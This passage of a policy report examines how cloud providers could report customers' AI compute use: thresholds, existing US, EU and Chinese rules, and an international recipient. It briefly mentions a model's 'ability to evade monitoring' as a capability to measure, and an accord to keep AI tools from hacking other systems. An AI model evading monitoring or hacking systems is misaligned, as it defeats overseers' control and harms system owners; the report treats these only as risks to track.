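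The combined total, like a single provider's figure, is only an upper limit on the size of any one job. The recipient can use it to decide which customers to ask about.

### Alternatives to counting FLOP

Spending is the easiest alternative to check, because it is on the invoice. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used both spending and FLOP. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final version covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The example rental, at $216 million, would exceed the $100 million threshold.

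A threshold set at a fixed sum of money would exempt larger and larger jobs as chips get cheaper, while better algorithms made each FLOP more useful. At $5 per chip-hour, $100 million buys up to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at $2.50 it buys twice as much. Discounts and investment deals also make the real price hard to establish, and a developer that owns its chips has no rental bill. Revenue is a worse measure, because a start-up with no sales can rent 20,000 chips with its investors' money. California's law reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which may be a fair way to spare small companies some paperwork. An earlier version of the bill put the figure at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

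Chip counts work better because a provider knows the number when the contract is signed, and the count applies to inference as well as training. It should be in H100-equivalents, because a newer chip may do the work of several older ones. But a chip count ignores how long the customer uses the chips. A customer that rents 20,000 H100-equivalents for one day can do at most 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1 percent of what it could do in 90 days. A chip count is therefore most useful alongside a running total of compute used.

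Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Tests during and after training help, and California officials have recommended independent testing at every stage of development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But compute providers can't run these tests, and a report triggered by a finished model's results would come too late to give early notice of its training.

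In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each token that actually came next)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and a lower number means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.9 means the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. At 0.69, they are about as uncertain as a choice between two.

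Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders then made a similar call for agreed limits and safeguards before each step up.

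Perplexity captures the efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses. OpenAI published perplexity results for 13 models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 used to take four and a half years, but at the new rate it takes less than eight months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because it captures these efficiency gains.

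Comparing companies is harder. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to guess, so Anthropic would appear closer to any fixed limit than it was. Measuring per character would solve this, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of their models had been trained on.

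Kaplan's reply in December was friendly but raised more serious problems. He published Anthropic's own curve, but outsiders can compare only its slope with OpenAI's because each company tests on its own code. His main objection is that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, with a log-perplexity of about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored lower on the capability index, at 137 against 149. He adds that developers can shift perplexity by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that limiting it would push them toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

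A simpler objection to using perplexity for compute reporting is that providers such as Amazon or Microsoft can't measure it, because they would need the customer's model and a text to test it on. So they couldn't use it to decide when to file a report. Perplexity could still be useful in an agreement among developers, and an authority could use the trend to judge whether its compute thresholds had become too high.

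### A threshold in steps

Keeping a record, filing it and showing it to more people carry very different risks for the customer, so separate thresholds make more sense than a single one. One possible set follows. All three levels use the customer's ceiling over a rolling six months.

Once a customer's usage reached 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 64 chips running constantly for six months, the provider would keep a full record of it but send nothing to anyone. From 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider would file a report with the recipient. It would also file one as soon as a customer gained access to 10,000 H100-equivalents at once, whatever the planned use, because a short inference job on that scale might never reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Once the recipient's combined total for a customer reached 10²⁶ FLOP, the recipient could give a limited summary to other readers. The provider would have no part in that step because it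 doesn't know the total.

In the example, the provider would file a report when the contract is signed, because the customer gets 20,000 chips. The total would reach the level for wider disclosure on day 58. If the customer rented a third of the chips from each of three providers, none of them would reach the chip trigger, but each would file on day 18. The recipient would still see the total pass 10²⁶ on day 58, as long as each provider kept reporting promptly.

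The low record-keeping level also helps when a customer uses many providers. Once one provider had filed a report, the recipient could ask the others for their records. If nine other providers each supplied just under the record-keeping level, the unrecorded compute would total less than 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under a tenth of the top level.

A filing level of 10²⁵ FLOP may be too low. About 640 chips running for six months would reach it, and many of the customers who do will be serving ordinary apps. Before fixing the number, the authority should ask each provider how many of its customers exceed each of several possible levels, without asking for names. If there would be too many reports to handle, the authority could raise the level to 3 × 10²⁵, but a customer could then split 10²⁶ FLOP evenly across four providers without any provider having to file on the FLOP count.

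Any set of levels will become outdated in two ways. As Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) observes, cheaper computing and growing investment push more models over a fixed line, so the authority collects more reports on routine work. Meanwhile, better algorithms let dangerous models stay below the line. Raising the levels would reduce the routine reports but leave more of the dangerous models unreported.

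The existing approaches to revision differ mainly in speed. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered, but a later version removed that power in response to opponents. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those are good criteria for a reporting threshold too, and they favour chip counts and ceilings over anything that depends on a model's behaviour. But the process is slow for a technology in which a training run can last three months. The draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the levels immediately if waiting would create a security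 risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's leading states approved it.

A reporting scheme could make ordinary changes at the yearly review and keep a temporary power for emergencies. The emergency power should let the authority lower only the filing level, not the disclosure level, because a mistaken disclosure to new readers can't be undone. Capability tests could also prompt an early review, for example if a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matched one trained with 10²⁶. Because providers would already have kept records from 10²⁴ FLOP upward, a lower filing level could apply to recent months as well as to future use.

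## What governments already collect

No American or European rule now in force requires compute providers to regularly send a government figures on their customers' usage. AI safety laws require developers to report on their own models, and export rules require data center operators to check some foreign customers. The United States was closer to general reporting in 2024 than it is now.

### The American order of 2023

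Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers, cluster owners and cloud companies. Anyone training or planning to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP had to report the training, the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights, and how they protected them. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

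Only the cloud reports concerned customers. A provider reporting a large enough cluster would have told the government the cluster's location and computing power, but not who was renting it.

The developer and cluster reports rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the law to demand information from leading developers. Under a rule Commerce proposed that September, companies would have reported every quarter on large training runs and clusters that were under way or planned for the next six months, and answered the department's follow-up questions. The Act bars officials from disclosing what a company has given them in confidence unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

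The US Commerce Department's cloud proposal of January 2024 covered customers directly, but only foreign ones. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to check these customers' identities and report on their model training. A French company that rented 20,000 chips from an American provider to train a large model could have appeared in a report, but an American company with the same contract could not have.

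President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce had not finalised either proposal by then and does not appear to have done so since. The identity checks in the cloud proposal also rested on a January 2021 order, which Trump left in place. Commerce could probably revive those checks without a new law, but requiring quarterly reports from developers would need at least a new decision to use the Defense Production Act.

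### Export controls and foreign customers

Since 2025, export controls have been the main reason the American government wants to know who rents chips. For years the export rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. A data center in Southeast Asia could therefore rent advanced chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

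The Bureau of Industry and Security initially offered faster approvals in exchange for information. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set out a programme for pre-approving data centers in specified countries. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to provide detailed information about their customers and that the host country had to give assurances about security. Operators that did not want faster approval had no reason to provide their customer lists.

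Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote use of American chips as it controls their export. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not voted by the end of July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility*, 2026). The bureau would decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, so any reporting duty would come from later regulations. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

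A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their services, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Two House members introduced it in June 2026. These reports might help investigators, but they could not produce a reliable total of any customer's compute use, because providers would report only when they suspected misuse.

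Supporters of the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security had "no authority to require a license" for remote use (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025). The bureau has since avoided part of this problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to ship or transfer chips to a data center that will provide significant compute to companies from China and other restricted countries. A data center that takes on such a customer after the chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Operators that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

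"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Each chip in the 20,000-chip example does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 16,000 units. The limit is therefore 750 of these chips, and the rental is about 27 times that.

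The rule adds up the compute at linked data centers, which share work over a network as if they were one facility. It does not appear to add up what a customer rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese company could rent 3,500 of these chips, 700 from each of five such operators, and stay below the limit at every one.

Commerce learns about a customer when an operator or exporter applies for a licence. It decides each case separately and could require regular usage reports as a condition of approval, but the licence requirement alone doesn't produce a continuing record of the customer's usage. An operator that checks a customer's ownership and finds no link to a restricted country doesn't report the result. Operators also need no licence to serve "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. That exemption depends on how the customer uses the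 chips, which is one of the hardest things for an operator to verify. American export law generally protects licence applications from public disclosure, unless the government decides that release is in the national interest.

The rule contains one explicit reporting condition. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive them without a licence if the party moving the chips files reports. The reports may help Commerce keep track of the chips, but the condition does not require cloud companies to report who rents them.

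All this concerns data centers abroad. The licence rule still appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because nobody exports anything. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case, because its definition of remote access depends on a foreign person using the chips from another location.

### American bills on developers' own models

The most detailed federal proposal on AI safety is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). In September, LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

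The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply to those that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Such a company would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give its names, addresses and contacts. If it is privately held, it would also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, a much lower threshold than the 25 percent that Egan and Heim took from banking. It would send a summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

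None of these filings has to include a compute figure or any information about customers. The Under Secretary would, however, publish the list of registered companies. The public would learn from it that each company had begun training above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not by how much or on whose chips.

The bill would give different readers different levels of access. Companies could redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but would have to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Only officials with a specific need to know could read the incident and risk reports, though state attorneys general could also request them. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to any records it reasonably needed. Those records could well include compute logs, so a verifier might see usage data that never reached the government.

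The legislative package that Senator Mark Warner's office announced on 21 July contains two relevant bills (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). King & Spalding describes both in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) and considers them unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends.

The Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model at least 21 days before release. The agency would receive the model's weights and the software needed to run it, which are far more sensitive than a usage report. But the bill defines a powerful model by its capabilities, with no compute threshold, and it applies only near the end of development. The agency could study a model closely without learning which provider had supplied the chips. A separate public registry would list the models.

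*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) presents Warner's data center bill (S.5054) as a response to the energy, water and infrastructure costs that data centers impose on communities. The bill would require facilities that draw at least 25 megawatts to report their electricity and water use to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the figures every year. It would also override contract confidentiality clauses that restrict these disclosures.

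The example's 20,000 chips would draw about 28 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling, so a data center that housed only those chips would have to report. The report would not name the tenant. But some AI developers rent whole buildings, and where the tenant is publicly known, a rival could roughly estimate the tenant's computing from a year's electricity use. The bill would therefore publish information about some customers' compute as a side effect, but almost nothing about customers who share a building.

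The US executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding. In the accord that Trump and technology executives announced on 29 September, companies agreed to work with independent auditors, develop internal controls and try to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). None of the reported commitments covers compute.

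### California and New York

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about new models and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers above a revenue threshold must also send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers have to know their training compute to tell whether the law applies, but they don't have to report it.

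The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have required much more information about customers. Operators of large clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train one. They would have kept records for seven years and shown them to the attorney general on request. That resembles the approach Heim and colleagues favour for most cases.

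New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It too applies to developers of very large models. They will have to publish safety documents, redacted where necessary, and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act does not require cloud companies to report their customers' usage.

A clause in the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. A state law that required cloud companies to report on their customers might survive, because the clause concerns duties on AI developers. But many large cloud companies are also developers, so a court would probably have to decide.

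### The European Union

The EU collects more information about training compute than the United States does, and has decided in more detail who may see it. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. The duty has applied since August 2025 and covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

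Every developer of a general-purpose model, apart from some open-source ones, must also keep technical documentation, which includes the computing resources and time used for training. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides a standard form, which marks each item with the readers entitled to it:

- The AI Office can obtain the training compute to two significant figures.
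- National authorities can obtain only the order of magnitude.
- Companies that build products on the model receive information about how to use it, but not the compute figure.

The form treats training time similarly, with an estimate for the AI Office and a broad range for national authorities. Officials must state a legal basis and a purpose when they request information. If the customer in the example trained one model with all its chips, the AI Office could learn that it had used 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a national authority would know only roughly how large the run was. The form shows that regulators can give different readers different versions of the same number, but so far they have done this only for figures that developers supply about their own models.

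The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable general-purpose models. It must protect trade secrets when it does so and need not include compute figures. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong on the list, but its developer can argue for an exemption, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. A model's presence on the list is therefore weaker evidence of compute use than its presence on the FRONTIER Act's register would be.

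Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need and requires them to protect trade secrets, keep the data secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. This gives them a legal route for sharing some compute figures abroad, but the article refers to other countries' regulators, so an international body might need a separate legal basis.

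The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come under a different part of the Act from general-purpose models. The postponement does not change the 10²⁵ FLOP notification, the documentation duty or Article 78.

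None of these duties applies to a cloud company as a provider of chips. A separate EU law requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database, where the public can see only national and EU-wide totals. The law's size threshold is much lower than Warner's and its data is much less public, but it also leaves out the tenants.

### China

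China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The companies submit a security assessment and documents about the model to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Developers who trained their own model are reportedly asked on the application form to describe the computing resources they used. If so, the Chinese government receives information about the training of some models that the American government does not receive.

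This registration requirement applies when a company launches a service to the public, regardless of how much compute it used. A company could train a very large model for research or internal use without registering it in this way. The authorities publish the names of approved services but not their compute use. Chinese officials may have other sources of information, including the state-owned companies that run some of the country's largest clouds, but no published national rule appears to require regular reports on each customer's FLOP.

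### One rental under the current rules

Suppose an American provider rents out the 20,000 chips in Malaysia. If the customer is a French company training a single model for the European market, the training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 15, and the company has to notify the Commission by day 29. Commerce may have a report on the chips' shipment, but no rule requires the provider to name the French company. If the customer's ultimate parent is Chinese, Commerce should learn of the rental from a licence application, unless the customer is running an exempt recommender system. If the customer is an American company using the chips to run a chatbot, neither Commerce nor the Commission receives anything about the rental.

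| Measure | Who reports to whom | What they report | Who else may see it | Status in early December 2026 | Covers customers' compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, developer and cluster reports | Developers and cluster owners to Commerce | Training runs, tests, cluster size and location | Confidential under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 | No |
| US cloud proposal, January 2024 | Cloud companies to Commerce | Foreign customers training certain large models | General protection for business secrets | Apparently never final | Foreign customers only |
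| US chip rule, November 2026 | Exporters and data center operators to Commerce | Licence applications; reports on some chip transfers | Generally confidential | In force | Some foreign customers, at application |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies to Commerce | Suspected foreign misuse, voluntarily | Not clear | Bill | Only if suspicious |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers to Commerce | Ownership, risks and incidents | Need-to-know officials; states that opt in; redacted public versions | Bill | No |
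| Secure AI Act | Developers to the National Security Agency | Access to the model before release | Public registry of models | Bill | No |
| Warner data center bill | Data centers to two federal agencies | Electricity, water and backup power | Public | Bill | Only indirectly |
| White House accord | No government filing reported | Audits and internal controls | Not clear | Voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers to the Commission | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP; training details on request | National authorities see less; public list of models | In force | No |
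| California law | Developers to a state office | Risks and incidents | Exempt from public records requests | In force | No |
| New York law | Developers to the state | Incidents | Redacted public safety documents | Due January 2027 | No |
| Chinese registration | Developers to the internet regulator | Security assessment and, reportedly, training resources | Public list of services | In force | No |

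The Remote Access Security Act is missing from the table because it would give Commerce a power without specifying any report.

No government covered here has a published rule under which it learns how much compute each large customer uses in total, across all providers and for both training and inference.

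## Deciding whether an international body should receive the reports

A government that collects usage reports must decide whether to keep them, pass them to partner states it chooses, or pass them to an international body. Alternatively, providers can file with the international body directly.

### Four routes for the same rental

Suppose again that an American provider rents 20,000 chips in Malaysia to a French company. The rental starts on 16 May, and the provider has 15 days to report it, the period the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

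If the report stays national, Commerce learns of the rental by 31 May, but no other government learns of it. Malaysia may notice that a large data center is drawing power without knowing who rents the machines. The provider could withhold the report, but it would risk a penalty.

If Commerce shares the reports with partner governments, it chooses which ones receive them. France might get a copy, but China almost certainly would not. Tax authorities already run a large sharing system like this, the Common Reporting Standard, designed by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies. Banks report foreign customers' accounts to their own tax authority, which sends the data to each customer's home country by the end of September the next year. On that timetable, France would learn of the rental more than 16 months after it began. Allied governments could agree to send urgent reports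 the same day. But Commerce could still withhold or edit a report, perhaps during a trade dispute, and France might never find out.

States report changes in their nuclear material to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes happened, which gives some idea of how fast an international body could hear from governments. On the same timetable, a compute body would hear from Commerce by 30 June, day 46 of the rental, with 44 days left. Commerce could still hold back the report, but that would be harder to hide if Malaysia also had to declare the rental, because the body would then have Malaysia's declaration without a matching report from Commerce.

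If providers file directly with the international body, it receives the report by 31 May and Commerce cannot edit it first. But treaties generally bind national governments, so Congress would have to pass a law ordering American providers to file, and could later repeal it. The closest working example is the EU's AI Act, under which developers notify the European Commission directly.

| Route | Who learns of the rental | When | Who could stop or change the report |
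|---|---|---|---|
| Provider to national authority | Commerce | By 31 May | The provider |
| National authority to partner states | Commerce and the states it chooses | Within days, or after 16 months on the tax timetable | The provider or Commerce |
| National authority to international body | Commerce, the body and its approved readers | By 30 June on the IAEA timetable | The provider or Commerce, less easily if Malaysia also declares |
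| Provider to international body | The body and its approved readers | By 31 May | The provider, or Congress by changing the law |

Direct filing saves a month in this example, but the Commerce Department could save most of that month by forwarding reports weekly. That seems much easier to ask for than letting American companies bypass the US government and report directly to a foreign organisation.

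### Which state can make the provider report

Malaysia has a straightforward claim because the data center is on its territory. It can require the building's operator to report, and it can inspect the building.

The United States can order an American company to report on what it does abroad. It already does something similar with stored data under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider that receives a valid American warrant to hand over records it controls, even if they are stored in another country. France can require a French company to disclose the compute it rents, but it has little power over a foreign provider that does no business in France.

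The United States also has a claim to authority over foreign data centers through the chips they use. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 export rule covers later transfers of a chip, even if its current holder had no part in the original sale, and still applies after someone builds the chip into a foreign-made product. The United States can therefore impose conditions on a Thai data center company that has no American office. But the rule concerns licenses for particular uses, and the Commerce Department would need to interpret it very broadly to demand regular reports on a Thai company's French customers. This power will also weaken as data centers install more chips made without American technology.

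Because the United States and Malaysia can both demand a report, the same chip-hours could be counted twice. International tax rules offer a solution. A multinational group with revenue above €750 million files one report covering every country where it operates. It normally files with the tax authority in its ultimate parent's home country, which forwards the report to the other countries' authorities. Those authorities can ask for a local copy if the forwarding fails. A compute scheme could likewise have each provider report its worldwide usage in its home country. The country hosting the chips would send only a short notice with the contract's reference number, which the recipient could match to the full report without counting the chip-hours again.

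### How nuclear and chemical treaties collect declarations

Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and sets up a national system for counting nuclear material. Outside the EU, plant operators generally report shipments, receipts and losses to that system rather than directly to the IAEA, and the state sends standard accounts to the agency. Inspectors then visit plants and compare the operators' books with what the state declared. When material crosses a border, both states report it and the agency matches the entries. In the EU, operators report to the European Commission, which forwards the accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the main nuclear treaty leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

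The Chemical Weapons Convention works in much the same way. A company that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical (30 tonnes a year for some widely used ones) reports to its own government. The government makes a yearly declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and also declares planned production 60 days before the year begins. Advance declarations would be worth copying for compute because customers usually book large clusters ahead of time. American chemical companies file with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the chip rules.

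These treaties make states responsible for the declarations because states can compel and punish companies, while an agency mostly can't. A state can also remove military secrets before a declaration leaves the country. The weakness is that a state may lie. In 1992 IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea and found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The declaration gave the inspectors a claim to check, but they needed the samples to find the discrepancy.

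A chemical company declares its own production, but a cloud company reporting compute usage would be declaring its customers' activity. Those customers would have no control over the report and might not see it, so a compute treaty should give them a way to correct errors.

Rival governments can also share reports directly with each other, as friendly ones can, instead of going through an agency. Scher and colleagues note that the American and Soviet (later Russian) treaties on nuclear missiles left verification to the two parties, which exchanged data and inspected each other's sites.

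### The argument for an international recipient

The argument for an international body starts from the fact that providers, chips and customers are often in different countries, so the government that receives a report may not be the one that most needs it. This is clearly true of the example rental. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes a real customer looking for capacity abroad, mainly for inference but also for training clusters. But this only shows that reports have to cross borders, which France and the United States could arrange between themselves.

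The next premise is that no single state sees a customer's total. If the French company rented its chips in equal parts from an American, a Japanese and a Saudi provider, each provider's government would receive a report, but none would see that the total had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is much less true for the United States than for other countries. If the US government required the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute to report their worldwide usage, it would see most of the total on its own, though it would miss Chinese providers and independent ones in places such as Thailand. An international body might be the only way for France or Malaysia to see much. Because the United States would give more information than it received, it would be the hardest member to recruit, even though the body would need it most.

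States could add up the figures without a central body if each sent its reports to all the others. Thirty states would need 435 bilateral agreements to do this, or a single treaty. The larger problem is that all thirty governments would hold every report. An international body could instead add up the figures and tell members only that a customer had crossed a threshold, which could reduce the number of people who see the details.

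The last premise is that rivals won't trust each other's summaries. The Chinese and American governments have little reason to believe each other's statements that no laboratory is running a secret project. An international agency can solve this only if it can check what governments declare, for example by matching two states' reports on the same compute rental or by sending inspectors. Without that power, it is mainly useful for adding up figures from countries that already trust each other.

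### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining advanced Nvidia chips. He said the company "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). GB300s belong to an Nvidia product line that the United States bans companies from selling to Chinese firms.

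The quoted words don't establish that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. They only call training likely, and they don't mention K3, any dates or the number of chips. Kratsios did not name the Thai party either. He also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, but *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that he presented no evidence that K3 incorporated those outputs.

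Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a copy of Stan's article on ChinaTechNews. The company does not appear to have answered the Thailand claim since, but it has disputed a separate allegation about servers inside China.

Whether the alleged conduct was illegal depends partly on who owned the servers. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company, even one outside China. But if a Thai company owned the chips and let Moonshot use them over a network, American export rules did not bar the service before November. The new rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements.

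Usage reports could have settled some of this. Suppose the provider was a Thai company that rented the chips openly to Moonshot:

- If Thailand had collected the report and kept it, Bangkok would have known the customer, the number of chips and the dates. Washington would have had to ask.
- If Thailand had shared reports with the United States, Washington could have checked its claim before making it public. China would still have had only American or Thai word for it.
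- If Thailand had reported to an international body that both rivals belonged to, the body could have told them whether Moonshot was on record as a customer. A Thai official could have blocked or delayed the report.
- If the provider had filed with the body directly, Thailand could not have held the report back, and the body would probably have had it sooner.

None of these reports would have shown whether the chips trained K3, because a provider can roughly tell that a customer is training a model, but not which one. The reports also could not have settled the accusation about Fable's outputs.

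The American government evidently lacked complete information. A few days after Kratsios's post, the Bureau of Industry and Security began compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely, and another of countries whose black markets supply China. Stanciuc adds that Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

A report also depends on the provider being willing to file it. In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described financing documents for 32 servers that Moonshot had supposedly rented for $64.8 million. The servers' owner described itself on its website as a drone distributor, and it had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot said the documents were inaccurate and that it had no business relationship with the owner. An international register of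 cloud companies would probably not have included either company.

The deal was also small by the standards of a reporting scheme. If each server held eight chips, each with a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the servers could have performed at most about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Under the thresholds suggested earlier, the owner would have had to keep a record but not file a report.

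### Objections and replies

Many governments would see an international recipient as a loss of sovereignty, especially if it learned about their armed forces' computing. A compute treaty could partly address this concern by borrowing an exception from the nuclear system, in which the United States opens civilian nuclear sites to the IAEA but can exclude those with direct significance for national security. But the cloud companies that serve ordinary customers also serve armies and spy agencies, and a rival would suspect that the most important projects had been placed under the exception. A broader exception would therefore make the reports less reassuring.

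International organisations are often slow, but one that only receives and totals reports could avoid much of the delay. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council three and a half years later, in February 2006. A large training run can finish in three months. Much of the IAEA's delay came from diplomacy over what to do, and receiving and totalling reports doesn't require a vote each time. Members could agree in advance that the body will automatically notify certain readers when a customer crosses a threshold. Decisions to punish someone would still be slow, so national governments should keep their own powers to act.

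Powerful members might also capture the body through its budget or staff. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. A rule against seconded staff, whose governments still employ them, would reduce this risk. Each national authority could also keep a copy of what it sent, so that it could challenge a total the body had altered. These safeguards make it harder to falsify figures but do less to stop a government from recruiting an employee who can read them.

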